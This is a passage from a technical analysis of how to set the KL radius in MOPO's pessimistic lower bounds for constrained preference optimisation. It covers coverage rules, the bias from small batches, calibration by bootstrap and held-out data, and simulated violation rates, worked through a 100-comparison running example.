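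The difference should be easy to see in 20 runs. When a constraint on the estimate is active, training raises λ until the estimate is about equal to the threshold, so even without selection bias the true win rate would be too low in about ten of the 20 runs. At the coverage radius, a policy chosen in advance would fail about once in 20 runs, so a much higher count would reflect the effect of choosing the policy on the same data. Five runs per setting, as in the published experiments, would be too few to measure modest failure rates, because a method that fails 20 per cent of the time has a one-in-three chance of showing no failures.

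The experiment also needs a control that constrains the estimate but uses a higher threshold. Any method that demands a safety margin will violate the original threshold less often, so the adversary justifies its complexity only if it gives a higher primary win rate for the same number of violations. It might do so because its margin grows when a policy relies on a few heavily weighted records, while a higher threshold adds the same margin for every policy. At the reported 4.1 hours per MOPO run, training for the four radii and this control would take about 410 hours on one A100 processor.

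## Choosing how far the adversary may depart

Agnihotri and colleagues used a radius of 0.15 in every published language-model setting. In the running example, a correctly signed bound at that radius rejects good and bad policies alike. The table shows lower bounds on the secondary win rate, computed from the same 100 comparisons as before. The true win rate is 0.42 for the new policy, which favours C, and 0.54 for the reference policy.

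| Radius ε | Bound for the new policy | Bound for the reference policy | Passes a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.56 | Both |
| 0.005 | 0.42 | 0.51 | Reference policy only |
| 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.49 | Neither |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.40 | Neither |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.29 | Neither |
| 0.82 | 0 | 0 | Neither |

On these data, only radii between about 0.0002 and 0.007 give the right verdict on both policies.

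The first small increases in the radius ε lower the bound the most, because the margin below the estimate grows with the square root of ε. Raising ε from 0 to 0.01 lowers the new policy's bound by 0.14, while raising it from 0.05 to 0.15 lowers it by 0.10. At a small radius, the new policy's bound also falls about twice as far below its estimate as the reference policy's does, because C's heavily weighted wins give the records' contributions a standard deviation of 1.08 under the new policy, compared with 0.50 under the reference policy.

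A large radius makes this difference harder to see because neither bound can fall below zero. The gap between the two bounds is widest, at about 0.16, near ε = 0.08. It disappears at ε = ln(1/0.44) ≈ 0.82, where the adversary can put all the weight on the 44 lost comparisons, and a larger radius changes nothing. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) describes the same kind of saturation in general, where an adversary with a radius of at least ln M can put all its weight on any one of M samples. For 100 records, ln M is about 4.6, but a win rate reaches its floor at a much smaller radius because many records share the lowest possible value.

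### When no policy can pass

With these 100 comparisons, every policy's lower bound falls below the threshold of 0.5 once the radius ε exceeds 0.009. The policy that meets the threshold up to the largest radius gives A about 78 per cent of the time. If the adversary has to keep the average ratio at 1, the limit on ε is about 0.012. Both limits are below the coverage radius of 0.0135, so the data are not enough to confirm at 95 per cent confidence that any policy over the three answers meets the threshold, although the reference policy does.

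Training cannot detect that the bound will never reach the threshold. Each step raises λ in proportion to the gap between them, so λ keeps rising. With the estimated secondary win rates of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 in MOPO's closed form, a rising λ moves the policy towards A. At ε = 0.15, the bound first rises from 0.15 to a peak of about 0.26, then falls to 0.20 as the policy comes to give only A, because the whole estimate then depends on A's records. By then the primary win rate has dropped from 0.55 to 0.41, below the reference policy's 0.46.

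How far a real run gets along this path depends on the learning rate. The printed algorithm uses a single learning rate, whose published value starts at 0.000187 and falls linearly over 10,000 steps. If λ starts at zero and the shortfall is about 0.3, plain gradient steps would raise λ only to about 0.3, and the Adam optimiser would raise it to roughly 0.9. The policy would not collapse onto A, but λ would no longer be related to the threshold. It would be a fixed weight on the secondary objective, determined by the length of the run, and MOPO was meant to avoid such weights.

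To prove their closed form, Agnihotri and colleagues assume that the starting policy's win rates meet the thresholds. A policy can satisfy this assumption and still have a lower bound that falls below a threshold. Lee and colleagues did not face this difficulty in their small test problems, where one action always had zero cost. No reweighting can raise an average of zeros, so the upper bound on cost for a policy that always takes this action is zero at any radius. Preference objectives have no equivalent of this action unless some answer wins every comparison.

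A developer can make a rough check before training. If the reference policy wins a share w of its comparisons, its bound meets a threshold b only if

b ln(b/w) + (1 − b) ln((1 − b)/(1 − w)) ≥ ε.

For b = 0.5 and ε = 0.15, w must be at least 0.75, however large the dataset is. Another policy may do better than the reference policy, but if the reference policy fails by a wide margin, the developer should expect difficulty finding one that passes. The developer can then collect more comparisons (if the radius shrinks with them), accept a lower threshold or less confidence, or let the algorithm return no policy, as HC-RLHF does after a failed safety test.

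### Sampling error and real change

The radius can protect against two problems, which call for very different values. One is sampling error, which arises because the dataset is a finite sample from a fixed population of prompts, answers and raters. This error shrinks as the dataset grows, and so does the coverage radius, 2.71/(2N). The other is a real difference between that population and the one the model is used on after deployment. Collecting more comparisons from the original population does not reduce this difference.

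A radius of 0.15 is far too large as protection against sampling error in the published experiments. The one-sided 95 per cent rule gives that radius for about nine comparisons, and about 0.0000085 for the 160,000 in the Helpful Assistant data. With that much data, a radius of 0.15 puts the bound some 219 standard errors below the estimate. MOPO uses eight comparisons per step, so 0.15 would be about right if each batch were a separate dataset, but training combines thousands of batches, and the error of the combined estimate is much smaller.

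Several methods for learning from logged data use a fixed KL radius to prepare for distribution shift. *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2022) treats the radius as the size of the shift that the policy should withstand, and estimates the policy's value under the worst shift within that radius. More data improves the estimate but does not change the radius. *Distributionally Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* (2020) argues that a developer who doesn't know the direction of a shift can often still estimate its size.

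A divergence of 0.15 allows a fairly large shift:

| What changes | In the dataset | After the worst shift allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a common kind of prompt | 10 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Share of a rare kind of prompt | 1 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Win rate of a policy that ties with its opponent | 50 per cent | 23 per cent |

The changes in prompts are plausible. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers were trying to provoke harmful answers in half of the task, and ordinary users ask for different things. A developer who can sample prompts from deployment could measure part of the shift. If medical questions made up 10 per cent of the dataset and 15 per cent of real use, that change alone would produce a divergence of about 0.012. The total could be larger, because coarse groups hide differences among the prompts within them.

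Still, 0.15 is hard to defend as it stands. Agnihotri and colleagues justify the lower bound by the estimation error of a finite dataset and do not mention a shift of any particular size. The adversary can't add kinds of prompts or answers that are missing from the data, and these may be the most worrying part of a real shift. It can, however, change how often the new policy gives each answer, even though the developer already knows those frequencies.

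*Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts* (2024) uses a narrower adversary, which can change how outcomes depend on the context but not how often each context occurs. A similar adversary for preferences could lower each answer's win rate, by a divergence of up to 0.15, but change nothing else. The new policy's bound is then 0.25 instead of 0.15, while the reference policy's stays at 0.29.

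These two bounds differ for the new policy because of the importance ratios. The rarity of a policy's answers in the old data affects sampling error, but it doesn't affect how much worse the policy does if people's tastes change, which depends on the content of the answers. An adversary that reweights whole records penalises uneven ratios in both cases, even with unlimited data. A developer who cares about both problems would do better to handle them separately, with a fixed radius for changes in preference and a further margin, shrinking with N, for the error in estimating the worst case within that radius.

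### Threshold and radius together

How demanding a threshold on the bound is depends on the radius the developer chooses. If a policy exactly ties with its opponent and its ratios all equal 1, its bound is 0.498 at the coverage radius for 160,000 comparisons, 0.42 at a radius of 0.0135, and 0.23 at 0.15. At a radius of 0.15, a threshold of about 0.23 on the bound is therefore roughly as demanding for such a policy as a threshold of 0.5 on the estimate. Keeping the threshold at 0.5 when adding the radius requires the policy to at least tie with μ even after the worst shift, which is much stronger than requiring it to be no worse than μ today.

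MOPO's moving threshold comes from a point estimate and doesn't account for this. For a policy that wins half its comparisons, the factor of 0.9995 puts the threshold only 0.00025 below the estimate. At ε = 0.15, the pessimistic lower bound is about 0.27 below the estimate, roughly a thousand times as far. An unchanged policy would meet the threshold only if the radius were at most about 0.0000001, which is the coverage radius for some 11 million comparisons.

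A milder form of the conflict remains at the correct coverage radius for 160,000 comparisons. The margin there is 0.002, so a policy must raise its estimated win rate by almost 0.2 percentage points every 500 steps to keep passing. That may be possible early in training but can't continue indefinitely. To let an unchanged policy pass, the factor would have to be about 0.996 at the coverage radius and 0.47 at ε = 0.15.

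Comparing bounds with bounds, as suggested earlier, avoids having to find this factor. At ε = 0.15, the threshold would be 0.9995 times the reference policy's bound of 0.29, and the new policy would correctly fail with a bound of 0.15. It would also fail at every smaller radius in the table, including zero, since its estimate of 0.52 is below the reference policy's 0.56. In this example, the comparison with an earlier policy is enough to fail the new one, and the adversary does not change the verdict. A relative threshold can also drift. Training updates it about 20 times, so if each policy only just passed, the bound would end about 1 per cent below its starting value.

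### The error from small batches

Averaging over small batches makes COptiDICE's upper bound too low, and for the same reason it makes MOPO's lower bound too high. Write Z for the average of exp(−v_i/χ) over the whole dataset and Z_B for the average over one batch. Batches drawn at random have Z_B equal to Z on average. Minus the logarithm is a convex function, so Jensen's inequality gives

average over batches of ( −χ ln Z_B ) ≥ −χ ln Z.

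Training computes the left side, but the bound requires the right side. With one record per batch, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, so each batch returns v_i. The term −χε is then best at zero, which makes the average equal to the point estimate. This happens because the adversary can only shift weight between records in the same batch, so it has no effect when each batch contains a single record.

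For a small radius, the size of the error has a simple form. A batch of n records contains on average only 1 − 1/n of the variance in the full dataset, so the margin below the estimate becomes

√( 2ε s² (1 − 1/n) ).

With batches of 1,024, as in Lee and colleagues' robot experiments, the margin shrinks by 0.05 per cent. With MOPO's batches of eight, it shrinks by about 6 per cent, and the bound in the running example rises by about 0.01 at both ε = 0.0135 and ε = 0.15. This error is much less serious than the wrong sign or the inflated ratios. Agnihotri and colleagues write that they use mini-batches "to overcome bias", but the mini-batches cause it. Their appendix also gives a version that splits the whole dataset into M batches. If M were eight, each batch would hold about 20,000 comparisons and the error would be negligible.

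The 6 per cent figure applies when all batches share one value of χ, as they do in both algorithms. Solving for a separate χ in each batch can only raise the average bound. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) studies this case for worst-case training losses, with adversaries limited by the chi-squared divergence or by a cap on each record's weight. It proves that batches always understate the worst loss, which corresponds to overstating the lowest win rate. The error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n with a cap on the weights, and as fast as 1/n with a penalty on the chi-squared divergence.

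In their experiments, which trained linear models to recognise digits and photographs, the error became negligible with batches of only about ten. That is encouraging for MOPO, but the error bounds also grow with the largest possible loss, which corresponds to the largest importance ratio for a weighted preference label. In the running example, about two-thirds of batches of eight contain no win for C, and with a ratio of 10,000 instead of 5, nearly every batch would miss the records that matter.

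Levy and colleagues also tested a correction called multilevel Monte Carlo. The algorithm draws a batch of random size, usually small and occasionally large, and computes the gradient on the whole batch and on each half separately. The difference between the whole-batch gradient and the average of the two half-batch gradients estimates the error from using smaller batches. The algorithm divides this difference by the probability of drawing that batch size, then adds it to the gradient from a small batch. On average, the result equals the gradient from the largest batch allowed. To match batches of 1,024 while starting from eight, the algorithm needs only 64 records per step on average. The gradients are noisier, though, and in practice a plain mini-batch with a well-chosen size and learning rate worked better.

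For the KL divergence, *An Online Method for A Class of Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) treats the problem as a function of an average and updates its estimates recursively instead of starting afresh with each batch. It covers an adversary that is penalized for divergence but leaves the case of a fixed radius open. *Stochastic Constrained DRO with a Complexity Independent of Sample Size* (2022) then gave algorithms for a fixed KL radius, with nearly optimal complexity for both convex and non-convex losses. The same difficulty remains in newer work on other kinds of adversary. In *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization* (2026), which limits how far the adversary moves the data points, the gradient estimate becomes unbiased only as the number of random samples per point goes to infinity.

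MOPO may not need any of these methods. The bound depends on one number per comparison, and solving for χ from those numbers takes little compute. A developer could recompute the numbers for a fixed sample of several thousand comparisons whenever the reference policy changes, then check the bound from the batches against the exact bound on that sample.

### Setting the radius from theory or resampling

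The coverage rule is the natural starting point for sampling error, with the allowances already described for dependent records and for a search over many policies. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) lists several stricter or looser conventions. One requires the ball to contain the whole true distribution, with a guarantee that holds at every sample size. This guarantee is for the divergence measured from the data to the population, as in Owen's method. For the six kinds of record in the running example, it requires a radius of about 0.31, compared with 0.055 for the large-sample version and 0.0135 for a single win rate. The smallest ball can still give a valid bound on the win rate even if it rarely contains the true distribution.

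Another convention sets the radius ε equal to the rate at which the chance of a wrong bound should fall as data accumulate, so that this chance is roughly exp(−εN). A constant ε is then legitimate, and confidence grows with every comparison. But at ε = 0.15 and N = 160,000, the chance of error would be about exp(−24,000), which is smaller than any developer needs.

*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) warns that radii derived from theory can depend on unknown constants and be much too conservative in finite samples. It suggests choosing the radius on validation data instead, or treating it openly as a design choice between robustness and conservatism. The paper deals with limits on how far data points move, but both suggestions also apply to a KL radius.

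The bootstrap can set the radius without such constants. *On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026), which concerns planning under rare disasters, resamples the data many times, measures how far each resampled dataset lies from the original, and sets the radius from those distances at the chosen confidence level. Its ambiguity set combines a KL divergence with a transport distance to stop a few extreme events from dominating the plan.

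Using this procedure to set the KL radius alone would work poorly with language-model data. If every answer is unique, each record counts as its own category, and a resampled dataset has a divergence of about 0.57 from the original whether it has a thousand records or a million, so the radius would never shrink. Resampling the estimated win rate makes more sense. In the running example, its 5th percentile is 0.35, which corresponds to a radius of about 0.015, close to the one the coverage rule gives. Agnihotri and colleagues rejected the bootstrap because it required too much computation, but it requires little here because the ratios are known and each resample only needs another average.

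### Setting the radius from held-out data

Held-out comparisons can show whether a radius works for policies that training has produced. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) does this for a purchasing problem. For each candidate radius, it re-solves for the best decision, then counts how often the worst-case cost is at least as high as the cost in validation batches. If no candidate reaches the target frequency, it keeps doubling the largest one. The procedure aims for a bound that holds often enough rather than the lowest validation loss.

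For preferences, a developer would train at each radius and count how often the lower bound stays below the held-out estimate. Both numbers vary by chance, so if each held-out batch is as large as the dataset behind the bound, a correct 95 per cent bound will appear to hold only about 88 per cent of the time. A developer who insisted on seeing 95 per cent would end up with about twice the necessary radius. Doubling the radius until the target is met also has a trivial end point here, since a bound of zero is never wrong. The developer needs fresh comparisons for the final safety test, because these were used to choose ε.

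### Setting the radius from a target violation rate

The most direct approach is to decide how often an unacceptable policy may pass, then choose the smallest radius that keeps the pass rate within that limit in simulations where the true win rates are known. The next table applies this to the running example, with 100 comparisons and a threshold of 0.5. The bad policy favours C and has a true win rate of 0.42. As before, only the number of C's wins in ten comparisons varies by chance. The good policy is the reference policy, with a true win rate of 0.54.

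| Radius ε | Bad policy passes | At least one of ten bad policies passes | Good policy passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 80% | 82% |
| 0.001 | 5% | 38% | 62% |
| 0.005 | 1% | 10% | 46% |
| 0.0135 | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 18% |
| 0.15 | almost never | almost never | almost never |

With one candidate and a tolerance of 5 per cent, a radius of 0.001 is enough, which is less than a tenth of the coverage radius. With ten candidates, the radius has to be above 0.005. The coverage radius is larger than these cases require, but it also protects against policies that are only slightly unacceptable, which the table omits. At a radius of 0.001, a policy with a true win rate just under 0.5 would pass about a third of the time. The smaller radius is a reasonable choice if 0.5 is just a round number and a win rate of 0.49 would do little harm, but not if the threshold marks a real limit.

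A larger radius makes the bound more pessimistic, which reduces one kind of error but increases the other, as the last column shows. Only more comparisons reduce both. For the reference policy to pass four times in five at the coverage radius, the developer would need about 960 comparisons instead of 100.
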